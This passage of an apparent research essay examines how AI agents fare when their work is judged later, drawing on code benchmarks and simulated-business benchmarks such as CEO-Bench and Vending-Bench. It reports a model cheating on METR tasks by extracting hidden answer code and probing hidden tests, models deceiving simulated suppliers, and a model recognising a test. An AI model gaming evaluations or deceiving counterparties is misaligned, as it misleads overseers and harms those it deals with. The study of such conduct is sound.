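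In the 1956 version, an analyst interviewed the manager to establish the lowest acceptable standard. For the invoice clerk, the analyst would ask whether one invoice a day was slow and whether a thousand was possible, then try five, fifty and thirty, until the answers settled between 30 and 35. The analyst then worked out how long work just below that standard would go unnoticed, which for the clerk was four working weeks. Routine check-ins didn't count, so a salesperson who reports every three months doesn't have a time-span of three months, because the report doesn't specify what the salesperson was supposed to achieve by then.

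Jaques later simplified the procedure in a handbook, *The Use of Time-Span of Discretion to Measure the Level of Work* (1964). He now measured a task's time-span from its assignment to its target completion date. If a person does one task at a time, the job's time-span is that of the longest task. If they work on several at once, the analyst considers only tasks due later than all the ones before them, and takes the longest of those.

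One of the handbook's examples shows that a task can span years without taking much of a person's time. Jaques found that a plant manager had tasks of two, three and five years, such as planning extensions and installing new equipment. These tasks determined the time-span of the job, but Laner and colleagues point out that they take up little of the manager's time compared with running the plant, where Laner and colleagues found no task longer than about 18 months.

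The 1956 measure is close to outcome span, since it ends when poor judgement would become apparent. The 1964 measure is a deadline, so it would end when the new equipment was due to be running, even if nobody could tell for another three years whether the company should have bought it. Saffo describes time-span as a property of people, the length of the longest task someone can successfully undertake, which sounds more like a consequence horizon. But the time-span of a job only establishes what an employer entrusts to the person who holds it. It doesn't include a success rate, so it doesn't measure how often people make five-year decisions well.

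Jaques claimed that time-span captures the level of responsibility in any job. His evidence was that time-spans rise with rank, and that people whose jobs have similar time-spans name similar amounts as fair pay, even when their work is very different. A book by Richardson reports a direct relationship between time-span and this "felt-fair" pay, according to a website devoted to Jaques's ideas. Laner and colleagues accept that the evidence gives the measure some support, but note that wage earners with the same time-span give widely varying estimates of fair pay. They conclude that people also expect pay to reflect things like physical effort, qualifications and ingenuity. Glacier's own wage earners refused to let time-span replace their existing job-grading system, even as a trial.

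The measurements weren't very reliable either. Different analysts got different results for the same jobs, especially at lower levels. The time-span of a senior job depends on its single longest task, which is easy to miss if the manager rarely works on it. Leaving out the plant manager's long projects would cut the result from five years to 18 months. Managers also tended to describe their subordinates' work as continuous duties, such as maintenance, rather than as tasks with an end date. Laner and colleagues still thought the method valuable for senior jobs, where analysts agreed more often and no other method could compare positions up to the top of an organization.

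They were more hopeful about adding other measures to time-span than about refining it. Crossman had proposed adding up the dollar value of the staff time, equipment and supplies that a manager lets a subordinate commit before checking for mistakes. The method wasn't ready for practical use, but it accounted for the resources at stake, which time-span leaves out. A company might review the price of a pencil and the price of an airliner after the same six months, even though far more money depends on the airliner's price.

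## What changes when the same work is judged later

To isolate the effect of judging work later, an evaluator would keep the work the same and change only when it is scored. Researchers have come closest to doing this with software. Automated tests can score a patch (a proposed change to a program) as soon as an agent submits it. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the program, can review it a few days later. People and agents then keep changing the program, and the patch may make their work harder.

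Agents tend to do worse at the later points, for one of two reasons. The later judge may have a stricter standard, and would have rejected the work on the day the agent finished it. Or an event since then may have exposed a problem that nobody could have observed at submission. For example, if the agent that sped up the backtesting tool left its new code undocumented, a strict reviewer would object at once. But if the code also assumes one stock exchange's opening hours, the tool starts giving wrong results only when the firm begins trading on another exchange in the spring.

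Let *p*(*s*, *c*) be the share of an agent's work that succeeds when someone judges it after an outcome span *s* by a standard *c*. Moving from tests at submission (*s*₀, *c*₀) to a later and stricter judgement (*s*₁, *c*₁) lowers the success rate by

[*p*(*s*₀, *c*₀) − *p*(*s*₀, *c*₁)] + [*p*(*s*₀, *c*₁) − *p*(*s*₁, *c*₁)]

When the same work scores lower in a later judgment, the drop can come from a change of standard or from what happened in between. In a hypothetical example, 60% of an agent's patches pass the tests, a strict reviewer would accept 40% on the same day, and the same reviewer would accept 30% after seeing how they held up for six months. The change of standard accounts for 20 points of the drop, and later events account for the other 10, which are the only points that bear on the agent's consequence horizon.

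### Tests and reviewers

In *Research Update* (2025), METR tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. METR scored the results in two ways. Algorithmic scoring used the tests that the original developer had written for the same change. For holistic scoring, a person judged whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work.

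The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts, each at a different task, and found none that the project could have accepted unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the developer's tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses such as verbose or brittle code. One had a fault in its core functionality that the developer's tests should have caught. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four, about a third of the time the original developers took to complete a whole task.

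In one of the tasks, the agent had to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. METR considered the agent's function to do the same thing as the human one. But the agent's function was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and didn't use a library function that already did part of the job. The reviewer could see all of this on the day of submission.

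METR followed this up with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a patch that someone asks a project to accept. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects, scored by automated tests. METR recruited four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI.

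The maintainers accepted 68% of those human patches, so METR reported the models' results as a percentage of that figure. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower on average with the maintainers than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but didn't meet the project's standards. METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a reviewer comments.

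METR also converted the results into time horizons, using the rough estimates of human time that come with SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when measured by the tests and about 8 minutes when measured by the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are uncertain because the problems cover a narrow range of human completion times. METR couldn't establish whether the time horizon doubles more slowly when maintainers judge the work.

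Both studies measure the first bracket. In the second study, METR put each patch into a copy of the project as it stood when the problem came up, so the maintainers reviewed the same code the tests had run on, and nobody had built on it in the meantime. A reviewer's objection that code will be hard to maintain is a prediction about the second bracket, but METR didn't check whether such predictions came true.

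### Code that has to support later changes

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents can keep a program working while its requirements change. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects. The versions in each pair are on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart. The agents start with the older version and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the newer version's tests. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. Each later round starts with the code from the previous one, including any mistakes. The published release now has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

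Each round gets a score between −1 and 1. If the older version passes 80 tests and the newer one passes 100, code that passes 90 scores 0.5, because it has closed half the gap. Code that passes only 60 scores −0.25, because the agent has broken a quarter of what used to work. The overall score is a weighted average of the rounds:

*e* = Σγ^*i* *a*ᵢ / Σγ^*i*

Here *a*ᵢ is the score in round *i*, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Both have an overall score of 0.6 when γ is 1, but the second agent's falls to 0.47 when γ is 2. Chen and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, MiniMax and DeepSeek dropped in the rankings as γ rose, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models climbed.

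Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, and newer models always did better than older ones from the same company. But most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked before. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, managed this in more than half. For 12 of the 20 models, such breakages became more frequent in later rounds. The researchers suspect that the agents dealt with the easy requirements first and then resorted to trial and error on the hard ones, though the increase could also be a delayed effect of poor decisions in early rounds.

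Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) object in *SlopCodeBench* that in benchmarks of this kind the agent starts from a design that people made, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own early decisions. In their benchmark, an agent starts with nothing and extends its own program through three to eight stages, without knowing what the later stages will require. In one of the 36 problems, the agent writes a tool for searching code. The tool only has to search Python files at the first stage, but the second stage adds two more languages and the fifth adds another three. An agent that builds Python's rules into the whole program at the first stage will have to rewrite much of it later.

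None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested completed every stage of any problem. The best, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages. This figure overstates later failures because each stage repeats the tests from earlier ones, so a mistake at the second stage counts again at the third and fourth even if its effects haven't spread. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages without the repeated tests, and 66.8% when only the functions spelled out in the instructions were counted. Across models, the pass rate on those functions fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems progressed. Orlanski and colleagues also cite work by Deng and colleagues, who chained 98 milestones and found that pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

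The code itself became more repetitive in 75.5% of the runs, and in 77% of them a larger share of its complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The evidence that these changes caused the later failures is mixed. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, the share of complexity in complicated functions fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The extra instructions may have distracted the model, but the cleaner-looking code didn't improve results in the later stages overall.

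Neither benchmark can separate the effect of an agent's earlier code from the difficulty of the later tasks. The last stage of a problem may be harder than the first even if the existing code is well written. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give an agent the same later task twice, once starting from agent-written code and once from code with a different origin.

### The same later task on two foundations

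Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran this comparison with 1,377 problems from four existing benchmarks. They first deleted the contents of the functions that the solution to the later problem would change, and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests of existing behavior and didn't already solve the later problem. The human and agent versions therefore behaved the same on those tests. The researchers then had an agent attempt the later problem on each version, and scored both attempts with the same tests.

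The table gives the percentage of later problems that agents solved on human code, followed by the percentage they solved on agent code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
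| FeatBench | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |

Agents succeeded less often on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of the individual figures are weak evidence, because each agent had one attempt per problem and the FeatBench row covers only 16 problems. The overall pattern is stronger evidence. In the 454 cases where an agent solved the later problem on only one of the two versions, it succeeded on the human version 64% of the time. That figure should be close to 50% if it made no difference who wrote the earlier code.

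A stricter standard can't explain this gap, because both versions had passed the same tests and Patel and colleagues judged the later work on both the same way. The gap appears only when someone tries to build on the code, so this study comes closest to measuring the second bracket. But the human versions come from public projects that the models may have seen in training, which could also explain the gap by making that code easier for them to work with. Agents also made all the later changes, so the results don't show how much trouble agent code causes human developers.

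Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of complexity and length generally didn't explain the failures, which fits what happened when Orlanski and colleagues asked for cleaner code. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. A reviewer could easily miss these, or consider them harmless, until a later change depended on them.

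Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were also in METR's study of maintainers, which used the same benchmark. The five models in that study scored an average of 24 points lower when their work was judged by maintainers instead of tests. Building one later change on agent code led to a loss of five points for Claude and one for GPT-5. The two kinds of loss aren't strictly comparable, and the second might accumulate over dozens of changes, but so far the choice of standard has made much more difference than later events. METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, yet its code did less harm to the later work here. This comparison covers only about a hundred problems, so that may be chance, but it's a reason not to treat a reviewer's dislike of some code as a measurement of its consequences.

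None of these benchmarks involves much waiting. The 233 days in SWE-CI are how long human developers took, and the agents don't have to wait that long. In SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.5 spent an average of six minutes on each stage. The later changes come from a project's past or from the researchers, so nothing an agent does affects which changes people ask for. Studies of code over real calendar time are much less controlled. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 public projects before and after January 2024 and found that complexity had become more concentrated in 59% of them, though the typical increase was small. Patel and colleagues cite studies in which code on GitHub became more repetitive and developers rewrote it more often as AI assistants spread. Many other things changed over the same period, and neither comparison follows a particular piece of agent code from submission onward.

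### Very large tasks that are easy to check

Agents can nevertheless build very large programs if they can check their own work as they go. Ryan Greenblatt argued this in April 2026 in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He estimated that on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and don't need new ideas, agents had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks.

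Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write its own tests and keep improving the program against them until its budget runs out. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it tries again. He set agents to work on two projects that he thought would take people between three and 30 person-years. He judged that the agents did three to 12 months of useful work, with bugs, missing features and low code quality. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and sometimes had to remind the agents to keep going or clean up their code.

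*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, offers firmer evidence. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and hidden tests check whether the new version produces exactly the same output. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251 and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need two to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, although agents also rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorized. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs.

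One could dispute whether these tasks are really months long. In the comments on the LessWrong version of Greenblatt's post, one reader proposed measuring a task's length by imagining an unlimited supply of people who each work on it for a limited time and then leave. The length is the shortest stint that would still get the task done. To rebuild a program that comes with tests, each person could pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, fix that one thing and leave. The reader thought stints of a few days might be enough, so the true length could be a few days or a week. METR's rule about bundles of independent problems rests on a similar idea, but here the pieces aren't fully independent, because everyone works on the same program.

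Greenblatt broadly agreed and thought a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely by that measure. He replied that an agent with a short horizon in this sense could still have a large effect, because many tasks can be split up and agents are good at picking up work from written notes. So they disagreed more about terminology than about what agents could do.

Another exchange concerned a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) that Claude had written almost entirely on its own. Greenblatt considered it roughly a year's work for one person. A second reader objected that it left out the hard parts and, according to a published critique, was over 100,000 times slower than an established compiler. This reader estimated more than a month of work, but less than a year. Greenblatt replied that Anthropic had never claimed it was a full replacement. Their estimates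 differ by about a factor of ten because they judged the finished program differently, so even a task's human completion time depends on the standard used to judge the work.

For the end of 2026, Greenblatt expected a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon of hours or days. A third reader noticed that this gap is too wide for a chain of equally risky steps, which would make the 50% horizon only about 6.6 times the 90% horizon. The reader suggested that some tasks contain a part that needs judgement or a new idea, and that an agent fails these tasks however many times it tries. Greenblatt agreed that this was roughly his view.

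The first reader also expected a huge team of short-term workers to make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and to leave code that was hard to maintain. The reader saw the same problems in agents' work. MirrorCode's scoring can't show whether this is right, because it ends when the last hidden test has run. Greenblatt thought he had since found ways to make the code mostly acceptable, though still not great.

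His explanation for the agents' success depends on their getting results while they can still act on them. He thinks performance drops most sharply between tasks that an agent can check itself and tasks that only its developers can check, during training or evaluation. On that view, a precise standard isn't enough if the result arrives after the agent has finished. An agent rebuilding gotree can rerun its tests after every change, but an agent that sets a price for six months gets only one result, too late to change the price.

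## Business simulations scored after months of simulated time

Testing a price that an agent sets for six months would normally take six months, and the result would not show what a different price would have earned. A program can instead simulate six months of a company's sales, then replay the same market with another price. The months pass in *simulated time*, while the run itself may take a few hours.

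Several benchmarks now score agents by how much money a simulated business has after a simulated year or more. These benchmarks come closest to directly measuring a consequence horizon. Unlike in the pricing example, though, the agent keeps making decisions until the end, so the final balance reflects dozens of decisions, and those from the last week have an outcome span of only a few days.

### A company run for 500 simulated days

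*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is its cash after 500 simulated days, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

The simulation advances one week each time the agent calls a function. Before each call, the agent can take as many actions as it likes by writing programs that can use any of 34 tools. It can set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development, add computing capacity, negotiate with large customers and post on social media. It can also search a database of orders, cancellations, support tickets and other records.

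The customers belong to 26 groups with different tastes. Each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden minimum quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product seems good enough for what it costs, and reconsider at each billing date, every 30 days. The agent sees who subscribes and who cancels, but not their preferences, and it has to pay for market research to discover some of the groups.

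The company's cash changes each day according to

*B*ₜ₊₁ = *B*ₜ + *Y*ₜ − *K*ₜ

where *B* is cash, *Y* is the day's revenue and *K* is the day's costs. Costs usually arrive first. Suppose the agent saves money by cutting customer support. *K* falls the same day, but problems now stay open longer and the product seems worse to the customers who have them. Their satisfaction, *S*, falls gradually because the simulator averages each day's experience with earlier ones:

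*S*ₜ = λ*S*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)*x*ₜ

Here *x* is the gap between the quality a customer perceives and the quality they expect at that price, and λ controls how slowly satisfaction changes. If λ were 0.9, satisfaction would take about a week to fall halfway to its new level. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, and some cancel at their next billing date. The reputational damage spreads to related groups and reduces the number of new customers. A week after the cut, the agent might see little in its records except the savings.

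Some delays are random. Research projects vary unpredictably in how long they take and how much they improve the product, and large customers may be slow to answer an offer. The market also changes in the meantime. Competitors raise the quality that customers expect, partly by catching up with NovaMind's improvements, and the economy goes through cycles that the agent sees only in delayed statistics.

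### Sixteen models and a set of fixed rules

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three made a profit in any run. Nine avoided bankruptcy at least once but lost money in every run, and the other four went bankrupt every time. The table shows some results from the July 2026 version.

| Agent | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.8 million | – |
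| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Under the fixed rules, the company charged $12, $25 and $55 for its three subscription plans and focused on one group of customers. It spent $6,200 a day on development and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising, unless cash fell to $100,000. It adjusted computing capacity and support as it grew, but did no market research and never changed its prices.

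The comparison favors these rules. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions on the same simulated market and reported the best one, so in effect they chose a policy after seeing 24 outcomes for the company. The rules also used the most effective advertising channel for their customers, which the agents had to work out from sales data. Even so, a few choices fixed at the start were enough for a good result 500 days later, so early decisions still mattered over that period.

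Which agents succeeded depends on the standard. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 did best at avoiding bankruptcy. They survived all three runs, though each lost well over half of its money. Only the top three models ever made a profit, and no model matched the fixed rules.

When a run is scored matters just as much. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash had fallen 37%, to about $626,000, by day 30 because the agent was paying for growth before it had much revenue. By day 500, the company had more than 12 times its starting cash. For GPT-5.5, an early score could have been too high. It reached $6.58 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000.

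If success means making a profit, it can therefore become *more* likely as the outcome span grows, at least for a while. A consequence horizon is better defined with a standard that accounts for this, such as doing at least as well as a competent manager would have by the same date.

A known end date also makes it worthwhile to wind the company down. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle of its best run. Both runs count as successes because the score is the cash in the bank, not the value of a working business. GPT-5.6 Sol's final 80 days tested little beyond whether it could avoid spending that cash.

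### Forecasts four weeks ahead

Each week, the agents also had to forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead. Chen and colleagues compared the forecasts from the first four weeks, when most companies were still solvent. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had much smaller percentage errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run.

Unlike final cash, these forecasts separate an agent's ability to anticipate results from its ability to produce them. But they aren't pure tests of foresight, because the agent makes three more rounds of decisions before the four weeks are up. For example, an agent that plans to spend almost nothing can forecast its cash easily. The comparison also covers only five models, so it can't establish that better forecasts caused the better results.

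The stronger models also made more use of investments with a lasting benefit. Improvements aimed at one group of customers are harder for competitors to match than general ones, so their advantage lasts longer. Claude Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into targeted improvements, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful case because it also has time-horizon estimates. METR (2026) evaluated it in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

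| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. Leaving out the cheating runs makes the interval far wider because METR then has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded, based partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared, that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research.

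In CEO-Bench, the same model made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. METR's estimates gave no reason to expect this, because a horizon of 11 hours, or even 270, neither rules out a profitable 500-day run nor makes bankruptcy unlikely.

The two results have no common scale because Chen and colleagues don't give a human completion time for running NovaMind. The simulated period is 500 days, or roughly 71 weeks, however long a person would spend on the work. At two hours per simulated week, the work would take about 140 hours, and at full-time hours it would take nearly 2,900.

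### Fifty days instead of 500

Chen and colleagues shortened the CEO-Bench simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximize their cash by the end. None of the models they tested finished with more than the starting $1 million, which suggests that long outcome spans alone don't explain the benchmark's difficulty.

This suggests that the length of the period doesn't explain the difficulty by itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that most current models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. Difficulty also changed when they kept the period at 500 days and varied how strongly competitors responded to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Weaker competition generally made the task easier, and removing competition made it much easier.

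But the shorter simulation also gives the company less time to recover its costs. With 30-day billing, NovaMind can charge each customer at most twice in 50 days. The fixed rules that did well over 500 days would spend about $330,000 on development and advertising in the first 50 days, a third of the company's starting cash. Claude Fable 5's most successful company was still far below $1 million on day 30. An agent with perfect foresight might spend as little as possible and finish slightly below where it started, which would count as a failure by this standard.

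So agents could fail in the two versions for different reasons. Over 500 days, an agent might invest badly or mistake a temporary advantage for a lasting one, while over 50 it might run out of time to earn its money back. To tell whether agents do as badly over 50 days as over 500, we would need to know what a good strategy can earn in each. For the longer period, Chen and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about $2.2 billion, but they describe this as an approximate calculation rather than a demonstrated strategy. It assumes that the company reaches all 26 groups and keeps their customers, then cuts the result by about half to allow for practical difficulties.

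### Vending machines

Testing agents on a simulated business over many months goes back at least to *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a single vending machine. The agent finds products and emails suppliers itself, and instructs a second agent to do the physical work, such as filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. Every action moves the simulated clock forward, and the agent can also choose to wait until the next day.

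Most individual decisions are simple, but there are many of them. Wang and colleagues note that runs exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and that every model Backlund and Petersson tested had runs that went off course. The agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck repeating themselves. These failures show that the agents lost track of the business from one day to the next, but not necessarily that they misjudged the consequences of their decisions.

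In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, the agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. The vending machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

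GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in late September 2026 with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models with six runs each: GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year. GPT-6 Astra's average is roughly a quarter of that. The best score has risen by an average of $822 a month. Every run covers one simulated year, so the increase shows that agents earn more in the same period but not how far ahead their decisions remain sound.

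The table compares five models' results on both simulations. The Vending-Bench 2 figures are averages, and the CEO-Bench figures are from best runs.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2, from $500 | CEO-Bench, from $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $71,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11.3 million |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $54,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $33,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about $5,700 | $12.6 million |

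All five made at least ten times their starting money with the vending machine, but three of them lost more than 90% of it at the software company. Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost twice as much as Claude Fable 5 in one simulation and finished with less than a hundredth as much in the other. The simulated periods are fairly similar, at 365 and 500 days, so a general ability to handle outcomes about a year away can't explain these results. Chen and colleagues note that the vending machine brings in money fairly steadily once an agent has found decent suppliers, whereas NovaMind needs large investments that pay off much later.

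In October, *AutoVend* (2026) extended the vending business to 20 machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices, all supplied from a shared warehouse. Four of the five agents tested did worse than fixed rules for managing stock, much as in CEO-Bench. Other 2026 simulations also build in delays. MerchantBench gives online sellers some feedback sooner and some later, and E-Commerce Bench delays their payments. Isolating the effect of span, though, requires running the same business over different periods, as Chen and colleagues did with 50 and 500 days.

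An agent may also behave differently if it realizes the business isn't real. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details of the original paper, including how the simulation models demand. It treated a supplier's collapse as a trap and a customer's complaint as part of the test. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and came 12th. The report doesn't establish that the model's suspicions caused the poor result, but they make the score harder to interpret as a measure of business judgement.

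Good scores can also mislead, because they measure only the money in the bank at the end of the first year. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real company that did this might face lawsuits or lose its suppliers in the second year.

Andon Labs has since begun a test with real businesses, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models come up with their own ideas and try to make a profit. In early December 2026 its page listed 15 businesses with 12 sales between them. Each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses usually spend before they earn, so these losses, like NovaMind's cash on day 30, are a poor guide to the eventual outcome.

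### Best runs, one market and weekly notes

A consequence horizon is the point at which a model succeeds half the time, and three runs per model are too few to locate it precisely. Reporting the best run makes this harder, because a model with a 21% chance of making a profit in each run would show a profit in its best of three about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second in CEO-Bench by its best run, but it survived less often than eight other models.

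All the runs in CEO-Bench also used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events. Agents are easier to compare because they face the same underlying market, but nobody knows how the rankings would change if, say, a competitor made its big improvements earlier.

The results also depend on the software around the model and on how much work the agent chooses to do. Chen and colleagues clear the agent's history at the start of every simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a file of its own notes, because existing agent programs didn't handle 500-day runs reliably. An agent that forgets in week 30 why it chose a price in week 10 may have kept poor notes, even if its original reasoning was sound. When they tried Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the companies' own coding tools, both models took far fewer actions per simulated day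 and did worse.

CEO-Bench is also easier than the six-month pricing decision because the agent sees new figures every week and can correct a bad price long before day 500.

Finally, NovaMind is much simpler than a real company. The simulator reduces the product to a measure of quality, so an agent can't have an idea for a new feature or misunderstand what customers want the product to do. The simulation also leaves out legal requirements, security problems and investors. Real markets can change in ways that no programmer has written into a simulation, so even a good one is a limited substitute for observing a distant outcome.

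### Varying the work and the span separately

A modified version of CEO-Bench could measure a consequence horizon much more directly. CEO-Bench suits this better than Vending-Bench because the agent can spend as long as it likes on a decision without using up simulated time. In Vending-Bench, every action takes simulated time, so extra work leaves less of the year.

The researchers would pause the company and give the agent one decision. The smallest might be to set a single price, which takes a person half an hour. A larger one might be to plan prices and advertising for three groups of customers, which takes about four hours, and the largest might be to write a complete operating plan, which takes about two days. Experienced managers would make the same decisions with the same information to establish the human completion times and a standard for success.

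After the agent's decision, fixed rules would run everything else for 7, 30, 120 or 480 simulated days. The researchers would tell the agent the scoring date in advance, because the best price for the next month may not be the best for the next year. The agent would succeed if the company had at least as much cash on that date as in a replay of the same market with a typical manager's decision. CEO-Bench already uses separate random number generators for different parts of the simulation, so a change in one part doesn't reshuffle chance events everywhere else.

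Three sizes of decision and four dates give 12 combinations. About 96 trials of each, spread over many random seeds, would estimate a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. The agent would make only one decision in each of the 1,152 trials. Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265, or less than $4 per simulated week, and at that rate the agent's decisions would cost under $5,000 in total. The larger decisions would cost more than that rate, and paying the managers would probably cost far more than running the agent.

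The researchers could then add outcome span to METR's formula for the time horizon:

*p* = σ(*a* − β log *t* − γ log *s*)

Here *a* reflects the agent's general ability, β has the same role as in METR's formula, and γ is how quickly success falls the later the outcome is judged. If γ were close to zero, the delay would make little difference, and an agent with a longer time horizon would also do better on outcomes judged much later. If γ were large, an agent could handle two days of planning for next week and still fail at a half-hour decision about next year.

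Setting *p* to one half gives the consequence horizon for each amount of work. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.4, for example, halving the human completion time would quadruple the consequence horizon. The real relationship might be less regular. Delay might matter only for complicated plans. The formula would then need another term, and the 12 success rates would be a better guide than any single curve.

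A second set of trials could let the agent revise its decision every simulated week. The difference between the two sets would show how much of its success comes from choosing well at the start and how much from correcting mistakes later. The managers would need the same chance, since people also do better when they can see how a decision is turning out.

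## What limits the steering of distant outcomes

An agent's decision might be less likely to count as a success if a company judges it after a year instead of a week, even though the work was the same. Luck, competitors and small early errors can all affect the result in the meantime, but they don't all affect the success rate in the same way.

### Luck, competitors and growing errors

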